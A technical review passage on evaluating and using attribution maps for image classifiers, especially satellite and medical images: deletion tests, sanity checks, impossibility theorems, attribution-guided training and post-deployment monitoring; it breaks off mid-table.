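In the experiments with planted cues, researchers could check an attribution map against the cue they knew the classifier had learned. An agency whose flood classifier starts to fail doesn't know which cues the classifier learned, but it can still check whether the map has a property that an accurate map should have. For example, deleting the highlighted pixels should change the classifier's output. Theorists have also studied what attribution scores can reveal in principle, and their results for integrated gradients and Shapley values are discouraging.

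### Deleting and restoring pixels

Deletion tests measure faithfulness, or how well a map reflects what the model computes. A program removes pixels in order from highest-scoring to lowest and records the model's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Researchers usually report the area under the curve of output against pixels removed or restored, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

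Suppose a program deletes an image a quarter at a time, starting with the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest. With one map, the classifier's output falls from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and the area under this curve is 0.33. With another map of the same image, the output falls from 0.90 to 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10, and the area is 0.61. The smaller area means the first map was better at finding pixels whose removal lowers the output.

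The result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested this on 116 breast MRI scans with a transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them. They filled the deleted patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which makes the transformer skip a patch altogether. The areas under the deletion curve for some of their methods were:

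| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black fill, random deletion lowered the output about as fast as any map did. The black value was far outside the range of real scans, so the model probably failed after the first few patches were deleted. The areas in that column are all close to one third, roughly the average for a three-class model whose output no longer depends on the scan. Attention masking separated the maps from random deletion much better. Many recent foundation models for satellite images are also transformers, so analysts could use attention masking with them, but for a convolutional network they have to choose a fill.

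Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. This seems slightly overstated, since Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places every time.

They also show that a map centred on the object can be unfaithful. In their example of a malignant tumour, every map for that class highlighted the lesion, and Grad-CAM's was the most diffuse. Yet Grad-CAM was among the most faithful methods over the whole test set, and HiResCAM did worse with every fill. (HiResCAM's guarantee of faithfulness doesn't cover transformers.)

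A hand-sign classifier gave a similar result. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 images. The Grad-CAM++ maps were sharper but less faithful on every measure. When the researchers masked each image with its Grad-CAM++ map, the classifier's confidence fell by 97.4% on average, which they attribute to the loss of context the classifier had used.

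However, this last measure favours broad maps. If a map highlights everything, the image stays intact and confidence doesn't fall. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution, can beat leading methods on existing faithfulness measures, and that the measures often disagree. Because unfamiliar-looking edits can confuse the model, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) proposes filtering out edits that make it predict an unrelated class. A precaution that takes less work is to include a random order of deletion, as Poolpol and colleagues did, and to ignore any result that doesn't clearly beat it.

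### Stability, overlap and random weights

Stability measures check whether a map survives a small change to the image. A program adds noise δ that is too weak to change the prediction, draws the map Φ again, and computes:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖

The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio, over many samples of noise, of the change in the map to the change in the image. A low estimate means the map is stable, but not necessarily accurate. A program that drew the same map for every image would be perfectly stable. An unstable map could also be accurate, if the network itself responds differently to nearly identical images. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training makes gradient maps more stable under noise, so a stability score depends partly on the network and not only on the attribution method.

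Overlap measures, also called localisation measures, compare the map with an outline of the labelled object. If 80 of the 100 highest-scoring pixels lie on the barn, the overlap is 0.8. Zhou and colleagues used such measures for their seal detector. A low score doesn't show that the map is wrong, because the classifier may rely on the gravel track.

Randomisation tests check whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random values, all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. If a method produces much the same map for a trained network and a random one, its maps can't help debug the trained one. A companion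 test compares the network with another trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, as methods that failed the test.

Later studies found that whether a method passes the weight-randomization test depends on how the test is set up. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) noted that results vary with how the random weights are drawn. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed. When an image has a single object on a plain background, most maps trace that object regardless of what the network has learned. A method that passes can still produce wrong maps, because the test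 only checks whether the maps change with the weights.

### Ten measures on overhead images

Klotz and colleagues tested how well such measures work on overhead images. They applied ten measures to five attribution methods (Grad-CAM, LRP, DeepLIFT, occlusion and LIME) on three datasets: Sentinel-2 scenes of Europe, half-metre images of Thailand, Indonesia and India, and Gaofen-2 scenes of China. Two measures score complexity, on the assumption that a good attribution map highlights few pixels.

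Without correct maps to compare against, they tested the measures for consistency. A slight disturbance to the image or the network should change neither a measure's scores nor its ranking of the methods. A disturbance that changes the predicted class should change the scores, and for the worse. The reliability score averages four results of this kind, and 1 is perfect:

| Type | Measure | Reliability |
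|---|---|---|
| Stability | Largest change in the map relative to the noise | 0.79 |
| Stability | Average change in the map | 0.68 |
| Randomisation | How much more complex the map becomes with random weights | 0.68 |
| Randomisation | Similarity between the maps for two classes | 0.60 |
| Complexity | Entropy of the scores | 0.63 |
| Complexity | Sparseness | 0.57 |
| Faithfulness | Fall in output as top segments are deleted (IROF) | 0.60 |
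| Faithfulness | Correlation between scores and the fall in output | 0.56 |
| Overlap | Top pixels inside the outline, relative to the outline's size | 0.52 |
| Overlap | Share of a fixed number of top pixels inside the outline | 0.51 |

The weaker measures are less reliable when a class covers much of the scene. If forest fills the whole image, every pixel lies inside the outline, so any map has perfect overlap. Complexity measures give poor scores to accurate maps of such scenes. In one forest image, an occlusion map that highlighted the trees evenly scored 0.08 for sparseness, while an LRP map that picked out a small patch scored 0.47.

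Redundancy in the image is a problem for deletion, as it is for occlusion maps. In one image of farmland, the output was still 0.98 after the program deleted the highest-scoring 10% of pixels, and 0.64 after it deleted half. A correlation between scores and changes in output means little when the output barely changes.

Klotz and colleagues found that deleting the least important segments first partly solves the problem. If the map is faithful, the output should then stay high for as long as possible. On the Sentinel-2 images, this order raised the reliability of IROF from 0.64 to 0.75 when deleted segments were filled with the mean value. With black fill and the usual order, reliability was 0.61.

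They advise analysts to prefer stability and randomisation measures, and to use overlap only where accurate outlines exist. They advise using faithfulness measures only with caution, deleting the least important parts first and filling deleted parts with the mean value. They recommend Grad-CAM as a general starting point because it is fast and had the best average over all measures, though no method was best on every one. On IROF, the five methods were almost tied, averaging between 0.58 and 0.61 across the datasets, compared with 0.47 for random maps.

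An agency that wants to diagnose a failure should be wary of some of this advice. The local Lipschitz estimate, the measure with the highest reliability, scored random maps above LIME on all three datasets. On the half-metre images, random maps scored 0.78, LIME 0.56 and occlusion 0.43. A measure that can score noise above a real attribution method can't show that a map is correct, however consistent it is. Grad-CAM's overall average also includes overlap, on which a map that reveals a shortcut outside the object should score badly.

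The reliability test has a similar flaw. Under this test, a measure's scores should get worse when a disturbance changes the prediction. But a map can faithfully explain a wrong prediction, and someone analyzing errors needs such maps. Klotz and colleagues themselves caution that reliability does not imply validity.

### A theorem about scores that add up

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the barn probability would rise or fall if the gravel track were slightly brighter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods, those that are both complete and linear, can't guarantee a better answer than a guess. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score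 it would have if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. The theorem also requires the baseline to extend beyond the small range of changes that the analyst cares about, as a black image normally does. The set of possible models must include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

An invented example with one feature shows the problem. Let t be the brightness of the track, which is 0.6 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at f(0.6) − f(0). Here are four possible models:

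| Model | Output at t = 0 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 (the photograph) | At 0.7 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |

Brightening the track raises the output of model A, lowers that of B and has no effect on C, but all three have the same score. Model D behaves exactly like A near the photograph but scores zero because its output on the baseline is 0.5, so the zero does not mean that the classifier ignores the track. The example extends to whole images because, by linearity, adding thousands of pixels that the model ignores leaves the track's score unchanged.

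Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible. For any local behaviour and any score, the set contains a model with both. It follows that, for any rule that uses the score to decide between two behaviours:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability that it correctly reports the first. Both are worst cases over all the models in the set. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

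A worst case might never occur in practice, so they also studied average cases. For the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, three of them image collections, and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. In almost all the tests, Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to guessing at predicting whether raising the feature would raise the output and at finding the features to which the output was most sensitive.

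Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images they were also no better than guessing. The image tests evaluated individual pixels, so they provide less evidence about regions such as a whole track or shadow, which an analyst would more likely ask about. The theorem does extend to groups of features, though.

The scores in the table correctly measure the effect of replacing the track with black, but the analyst had asked about making it brighter. The gradient would have distinguished models A, B and C, whose slopes at 0.6 are 2, −2 and 0. But it describes only very small changes, and a model's slope could change sign at 0.61.

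### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their question precisely and then run the model on images that answer it. They also calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the analyst wants to distinguish a model that ignores the feature from one whose output changes by at least ε within a range δ. She tries n random values and reports reliance if the output ever changes by more than ε. She never raises a false alarm, and her sensitivity is at least:

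1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the sensitivity after n runs is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five runs give 0.92. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary independently. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs. The output of a real network can also change much faster than L = 1 allows, which would require more runs.

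An analyst can avoid most of these queries by changing the suspected cue as a whole. Painting grass over the gravel track, for example, takes one query per photograph. But she has to suspect a cue before she can edit it. Attribution maps may still suggest what to edit, though the theorem does not guarantee that they will suggest the right cue.

### Later theorems

Later work has mostly extended the theorem, although some of it shows what extra information would help. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the possible models more than the prediction alone does. More exactly, the models that fit both the prediction and the explanation must be less able, as a set, to fit random labels than the models that fit the prediction. By this standard, even the gradient is uninformative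 if the model could be any differentiable function, because tiny wiggles in the function around the image can produce any gradient there without changing the function elsewhere.

Gradients become informative if the analyst knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small, or has a certificate that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the image. Günther and colleagues worked with tabular data and leave the consequences for image classifiers to future research. Their result suggests computing attribution maps for many slightly altered copies of an image instead of relying on a single map, though a finite number of copies would not amount to a certificate.

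Averaging attribution scores over many images doesn't necessarily make them more reliable. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a model that clearly depends on a feature whose Shapley value is zero on every possible data point. This can happen because the calculation also runs the model on unrealistic combinations of features, where its output can cancel the real effect. They also prove that if the analyst first shuffles each feature independently across the dataset, a small average score means that the feature hardly matters. That could work for a crop classifier that uses a table of average band values, but shuffling the pixels of photographs independently would produce noise, and a small score on noise would be little evidence about real scenes.

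*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rank the same two features in opposite orders. Neighbouring satellite bands are often strongly correlated, so an agency might train two equally accurate crop classifiers, one relying more on one band and the other on its neighbour. If a new sensor records only one of the bands differently, the classifiers could fail to very different degrees. The agency should therefore compute attributions for the classifier it has deployed, not for a retrained copy.

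### Why new imagery makes this harder

An attribution score describes one image relative to one baseline. If haze raises the brightness of the gravel from 0.6 to 0.9, neither the score nor the gradient at 0.6 limits the classifier's output at 0.9, so the analyst can't use maps of the source images to predict how the classifier will respond to the haze. New maps of the hazy images would describe the classifier's behaviour on those images, but wouldn't by themselves explain what changed.

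The baseline also becomes ambiguous. Many analysts use the average value of each band, which may differ between the source and target images. If every pixel from a new provider is brighter by 0.1 and the analyst keeps the old baseline, integrated gradients can give non-zero scores to plain ground that used to score zero. If she uses the new average instead, the scores for the two sets of images are measured from different baselines, so she can't compare them directly. The Shapley axioms don't settle the choice because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, they don't specify how to value the model's output when features are missing. Computing both versions is safest, as with other choices of baseline.

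Tests of faithfulness can mislead on new images. If a classifier gives a missed barn a probability of 0.05, the area under the deletion curve can't exceed 0.05 unless deleting pixels raises the output, so every map of the image looks extremely faithful, including a random one. The insertion test makes every map look poor. An analyst who compared average areas between source and target images would mostly measure the fall in the classifier's confidence.

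There seems to be little direct evidence on whether attribution maps become less faithful when the imagery changes. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) has the closest recent result, but it concerns language models. It studied explanations built from a dictionary of features and adapted the dictionary to unfamiliar text. One step of the adaptation completely closed a faithfulness gap of 7.63 but lowered another quality score from 0.74 to 0.44. The result may not carry over to image attribution, because such a dictionary is fitted to particular data and can go out of date, whereas gradients and occlusion have no fitted part.

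Researchers could use the paired solar-panel photographs to test directly whether an attribution method is less faithful on the IGN images than on the Google ones. They could take the panels that the classifier detects with similar confidence in both images and run a deletion test on each image, once in the order given by the attribution map and once in a random order. If the map's advantage over the random order is smaller on the IGN images, the method is less faithful there. They should repeat the test with several fills, because a fill that looks natural in one provider's images may look strange in the other's.

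## Training a model to look at the right region

A deletion test checks whether an attribution map accurately describes a classifier. Some researchers instead use the maps to change the classifier. If a barn classifier fails in the next province because it relies on gravel tracks, training it to respond to the barns should raise its accuracy there and move its maps onto the barns. In experiments, such training has often raised accuracy on images that differ from the training data, but the classifiers with the best maps have not reliably been the most accurate.

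### How the training works

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised gradients in the wrong places. For each training image n, the user supplies a mask A, which is 1 at every pixel d that should not matter and 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class k and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability. The second term grows when the output responds to masked pixels, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small. Ross and colleagues discouraged reliance on the masked pixels instead of deleting them, because a person may draw the mask imprecisely.

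One test of gradient penalties used images of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in a random corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. Penalising gradients inside the patches raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level the network reached on digits without patches.

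The penalty has a weakness when there are only two classes. Let p be the probability of "barn" and z the raw score for "barn" minus the raw score for "no barn". Then:

∂/∂x [log p + log(1 − p)] = (1 − 2p) × ∂z/∂x

At p = 0.5 the penalty is zero, even if the network responds strongly to the track. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by being less confident. GradMask, a later method, avoids this by penalising the gradient of the difference between the two raw scores.

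Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, introduced a method that doesn't use gradients as explanations at all. ActDiff runs each training image through the network twice, once intact and once with the pixels outside the relevant region shuffled. It then penalises the distance between the two sets of internal activations, o:

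L = classification loss + λ ‖o(x shuffled) − o(x)‖

They also tried an adversarial version, which trains a second network to tell the two sets of activations apart and trains the classifier to make them indistinguishable.

### Better accuracy without better maps

Viviano and colleagues initially believed that attribution maps could show why a model generalises badly. They reasoned that, if so, training a network to ignore the wrong regions should improve both its maps and its accuracy.

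In one experiment on simple synthetic images, a network had to tell one cross from two, but the position of a box in one of the bottom corners also revealed the answer. The box switched corners in the test images, and an ordinary network got every image wrong. Methods that discouraged reliance on the box improved both the attribution maps and the test results, although the two gradient penalties made training unstable.

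The researchers then built two harder tests from chest X-rays. In the first, networks had to recognise enlarged hearts in images from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from PadChest and 90% of the others from NIH. The 2,770 test images reversed this pattern. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections visibly differ.

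In the second test, networks had to recognise pneumonia in X-rays, and the misleading cue was whether the rays had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The cue again matched the diagnosis in 90% of the 2,696 training images, and the pattern was reversed in the 1,348 test images. Boxes around the signs of pneumonia marked the relevant regions.

The team trained each type of network, a ResNet-18, ten times. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means that the network ranks patients backwards. To score a map, they took as many of its strongest pixels as the relevant region contained, and divided the number of pixels in both by the number in either. The overlaps below are for integrated gradients:

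| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled surroundings only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

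On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, close to the 0.76 that an ordinary network reached when the training data contained no misleading link. But its maps had the lowest overlap of any method, and overlap also fell when measured with gradients and occlusion maps. GradMask's maps were among the best, but its AUC was no better than guessing, so an analyst who chose between the two networks by their maps would have picked the worse classifier.

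The enlarged-heart results are less clear. ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the AUC. Across the six methods, the correlation between AUC and overlap is about 0.5, compared with −0.1 for pneumonia, but six averages are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero. When Viviano and colleagues plotted every training run separately, they found a positive relationship between AUC and overlap only in the synthetic images.

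The methods can also worsen a classifier's performance when there is no shortcut to remove. When hospital and disease were unrelated, ActDiff lowered the AUC for detecting enlarged hearts from 0.93 to 0.63, while GradMask left it almost unchanged at 0.94.

Even the gains under shift may be hard to reproduce in practice, because the researchers chose the settings and the best stage of training using validation images with the same reversed link as the test images. But an agency rarely has labelled images from the conditions in which its classifier will fail. Delzer and Bender found that choosing settings is unreliable when the validation set contains few examples that break the shortcut.

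### Could the masks or the maps be at fault?

These results don't show that relying on the wrong region is harmless. The circular mask was crude, and a hospital's scanner and image processing affect how the heart looks as well as the edges of the picture. A network could rely only on pixels inside the mask and still recognise the hospital from them. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't remove misleading cues within the relevant region, and they warn that they used small samples and large artificial shifts.

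A relationship would have been hard to detect in the pneumonia maps. If the boxes covered a tenth of an image, for example, random pixels would score about 0.05, the same as the ordinary network's maps. The maps may also not have been faithful, although a fault in one attribution method is unlikely to be the explanation, since three methods agreed on ActDiff.

Even accurate maps and masks might not restore the link. Networks trained only with shuffled surroundings generalised better than ordinary networks, although their maps still highlighted patients' shoulders. Shuffling may have removed any consistent association between the shoulders and the disease, so that the shoulders could still affect the output but no longer pushed it systematically towards the wrong answer. A map shows that a region affects the output, but not whether the network learned to use that region as evidence for a class.

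If retraining moves a crop classifier's attribution maps from the hedges to the fields, the agency can't conclude that the classifier will work on images from a new sensor, since the sensor changes how the fields look too. It also shouldn't reject a retrained classifier only because its maps still highlight some hedges. It has to measure the classifier's accuracy on images from the new sensor.

### Later tests of the link

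In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices. They also trained a version to keep its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the image was cropped or flipped. This raised the share of maps whose strongest pixel fell on the tumour from 27% to 36%. An insertion test of faithfulness improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but a deletion test worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 and a third measure stayed at 0.57. The maps therefore peaked on the tumour more often, but did not clearly become better descriptions of what the network used.

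Improvements in attribution maps may also depend on the method used to produce them. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), training moved the maps onto objects most strongly when they were produced with the same attribution method used in training. The gains carried over only partly to another method.

Using a training penalty to force attribution maps onto an object can also reduce accuracy. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several such penalties on everyday photographs. For a transformer, two penalties on gradient-based maps raised the share of maps that hit the object from 87% to 91% but lowered accuracy from 79% to 70–71%. On a ResNet-101, the same two penalties raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

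Chen and colleagues also ran a control that used the same masks without attribution, replacing the backgrounds of some training images with a plain colour. Averaged over three networks and two datasets, accuracy was 64.2% with ordinary training, 67.6% with this control and 68.6% with their attribution-based method. So about three quarters of the gain came from having the masks. None of these tests used images from a new source.

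In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested networks on images from new sources but did not use attribution maps in training. They trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on other NIH images and on images from Stanford and Hanoi, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network. For each finding a network reported, they measured how concentrated its attribution map was on the chest.

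They then calculated the chance that a correct finding had a more concentrated map than a false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the convolutional network with Grad-CAM, it was 0.48 at NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The margin by which the network's score exceeded its threshold separated correct findings from false ones better at all three, with 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69.

Combining the maps with the network's confidence didn't help either. At NIH, after adjusting for confidence, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so an error detector fitted there used concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed, and adding the maps made the detector worse.

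Maps can easily concentrate on a region as large as the whole chest, and fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's reported findings had maps less concentrated there than a uniform map would be. A more specific region might have worked better. But these results raise another practical problem, because a rule about good maps that an agency learns from its old images may be backwards for new ones.

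### Separating the label from the shortcut

Sometimes nobody has drawn masks, but the suspected shortcut is on record for every image. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, designed a method for this case. It trains one network to predict the label and another to predict the shortcut, such as the background. It then penalises any similarity S between their Grad-CAM maps:

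L = label loss + λ_c × shortcut loss + λ_s × S(label map, shortcut map)

They tested it on four collections of images. Spawrious, which consists of generated pictures of dogs, comes in an easy and a hard version, and the backgrounds for each breed change between training and testing. Each cell below gives average accuracy, followed by accuracy in the worst combination of label and shortcut. GroupDRO is an established method that gives extra weight to the group with the highest loss. The eX2L column is for the version that compares maps by their mean absolute difference:

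| Images | Shortcut | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | eX2L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colour | 33% / 25% | 66% / 64% | 69% / 68% |
| Landbirds and waterbirds | Background | 63% / 24% | 91% / 86% | 90% / 87% |
| Hair colour in faces | Gender | 96% / 40% | 92% / 84% | 91% / 83% |
| Dog breeds, easy | Background | 91% / 84% | 95% / 90% | 94% / 88% |
| Dog breeds, hard | Background | 77% / 55% | 78% / 54% | 82% / 66% |

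The comparison with ordinary training favors eX2L because eX2L drew its training images equally from every group, while ordinary training drew them at random. In preliminary runs on the birds, eX2L's worst-group accuracy was 86% with balanced sampling and 53% with random sampling. GroupDRO is a fairer comparison because it also used balanced sampling. eX2L clearly beats GroupDRO only on the hard dog images. On those images, worst-group accuracy varied a lot over three runs, with a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points, and eX2L's advantage over GroupDRO shrank from 11.9 points to 2.8 with a larger network, ConvNeXt-Base.

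Medina and colleagues fully tested five ways of comparing the maps in eX2L. On the hard dog images, three of them had lower accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and in the worst group. One scored only 61% on average and 38% in the worst group. On the faces, all five had lower average accuracy than ordinary training but much higher accuracy in the worst group.

It isn't clear that eX2L works by making the network use the right region. It did well on the coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so the network couldn't have avoided the colour by using another part of the image. On the birds, separate maps wouldn't prove that the network ignores the background, because Wang and Lu's experiments suggest that information from a lake can reach a late layer through the cells that represent the bird.

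The face example also shows that separating the maps can be the wrong aim. Medina and colleagues point out that hair is relevant to both hair colour and gender, so the two maps should overlap. A similar problem could arise with satellite images. An agency usually knows which sensor took each image and could easily train a second network to predict it. But the sensor affects every pixel, including those that show crops, so a penalty on overlap might push the crop classifier away from the fields.

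### Camera traps and overhead images

Camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife from a fixed position, are a natural test for these methods. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) explains that each camera records the same background repeatedly and that classifiers learn to rely on it. It cites a study of Canadian parks in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones.

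*From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution-guided training on camera-trap photographs from four locations. Its method, ALIGN, trains a second network to draw the masks, then trains the classifier to match its Grad-CAM maps to them. When the training and test photographs came from the same location, ALIGN beat ordinary training by 2 to 6 percentage points at three locations and did 4 points worse at the fourth. These figures don't show whether ALIGN reduces reliance on the background, because the background can help at a familiar location.

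Their test on a different set of images does involve a shift, because they trained on one of four collections of everyday photographs and tested on each of the other three. Over the 12 combinations, ALIGN averaged 65.9%, against 64.6% for ordinary training. It did worse than ordinary training in four of them, including one where accuracy fell from 73.4% to 65.8%.

The quality of the masks seems to matter. When Hong and colleagues used masks from a general-purpose segmentation model, accuracy within each of the four collections was 0.1 to 2.7 points lower than with no masks. They write that these masks improved performance, but their table shows the opposite for these collections. On one collection, however, training the maps to match the brightness of each photograph gave 86.90% accuracy, almost the same as ALIGN's 86.91%. Brightness gives little information about where the object is, so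 at least some of the benefit may come from constraining the maps, regardless of what they are trained to match.

Tests of attribution-guided training on satellite or aerial images are hard to find. Camera-trap researchers often take a simpler approach, which *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) describes as increasingly common. A detector finds the animal, and the classifier receives only that part of the photograph. In a close parallel, Shaya's networks trained on cropped radar images still lost most of their accuracy in new scenes. Unlike a penalty on attribution maps, cropping guarantees that the classifier can't use anything outside the crop. But it also discards legitimate evidence, such as the farmyard that helps distinguish a poultry barn from a warehouse.

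## Tracking attributions after deployment

Before release, an agency can test a retrained or cropped classifier on labelled images. After release, new images arrive without labels, so the agency can't measure accuracy directly. It can't infer accuracy from the detections alone either, because a map showing half as many solar panels as expected in a new region could mean that the classifier is missing them or that the region has few. Some researchers have proposed monitoring the classifier's attributions, which can be computed without labels, and raising an alarm when they change.

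### Checking a map against a registry

An operator can sometimes check a classifier's output against independent records, without any attribution method. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2022), in *Towards unsupervised assessment with open-source data*, did this with a system that finds solar panels in IGN photographs and estimates their capacity. They ran it over nine French départements, about 52,000 square kilometres, and added up the estimated capacity Ĉ in each town. They then compared it with the capacity C in France's public registry:

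error = |C − Ĉ| / C

The average error was 47% across the towns and 18% on the test images. Kasmi and colleagues conclude that the test set overstates accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

However, they treated the whole test set as one town, so overestimates and underestimates could cancel out. Dividing the total estimated capacity by the total registered capacity gives a fairer comparison:

| Area | Average error per town | Estimated capacity / registered capacity |
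|---|---|---|
| Test images, as one town | 18% | 0.82 |
| Nord | 130% | 2.39 |
| The other eight départements | 27% to 44% | 0.84 |
| All nine départements | 47% | 0.96 |

Outside Nord, the total is about as accurate as it was on the test images. The check is therefore strong evidence of a problem in Nord but only weak evidence of a general decline.

The registry also can't show what the system mistook for panels in Nord. Filtering the detections there with a map of buildings reduced their number from 15,393 to 9,524 and the average error from 224% to 130%, so many of the false detections were probably not on roofs.

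The registry may also be wrong, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the classifier failed. In their 2026 audit, Kasmi and colleagues found that privacy rules had removed 14,019 municipalities with detected panels from the detailed public data. Towns served by small local electricity distributors also had 42% lower registry coverage than other towns in the same département.

Checking a small sample by hand avoids this problem. The audit gives a formula for the margin of error on the corrected capacity, as a share of the total:

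± z × √[(1 − P) / (P × n_P) + (1 − R) / (R × n_R)]

P is precision, R is recall, n_P is the number of detections checked, n_R is the number of known panels checked, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.61, checking 200 detections and 200 known panels gives a margin of about 13%.

The audit also shows why an operator should check the final map as well as the classifier. The model's recall was 0.84, but only 61% of the panels remained after the later processing steps. The model's attribution maps could not explain this loss, because another program had discarded panels that the model had found.

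### Explanation shift

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, developed a way to detect changes in attributions:

1. Compute attributions, such as Shapley values, for held-out data from the same source as the training data.
2. Compute them for the new data, using the same model.
3. Train a second classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart.
4. Measure its AUC on attributions it was not trained on. A value well above 0.5 raises the alarm.

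Monitoring attributions can prevent some false alarms. Suppose a crop model receives the near-infrared brightness n and the blue brightness b of each field, and computes f = 2n. Haze then raises every blue value by 0.1. A test on the inputs detects the change, but the attribution for blue stays at zero because the model ignores it. Mougan and colleagues simulated a similar case by shifting an input unrelated to the answer. The inputs changed detectably, but the attributions and predictions didn't.

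The reverse can also happen. Let x₁ be 1 if a field is greener than average in May and −1 if it is not, and let x₂ be the same for August. The model computes f = x₁x₂, and all four combinations are equally common in the training data:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Shapley value of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
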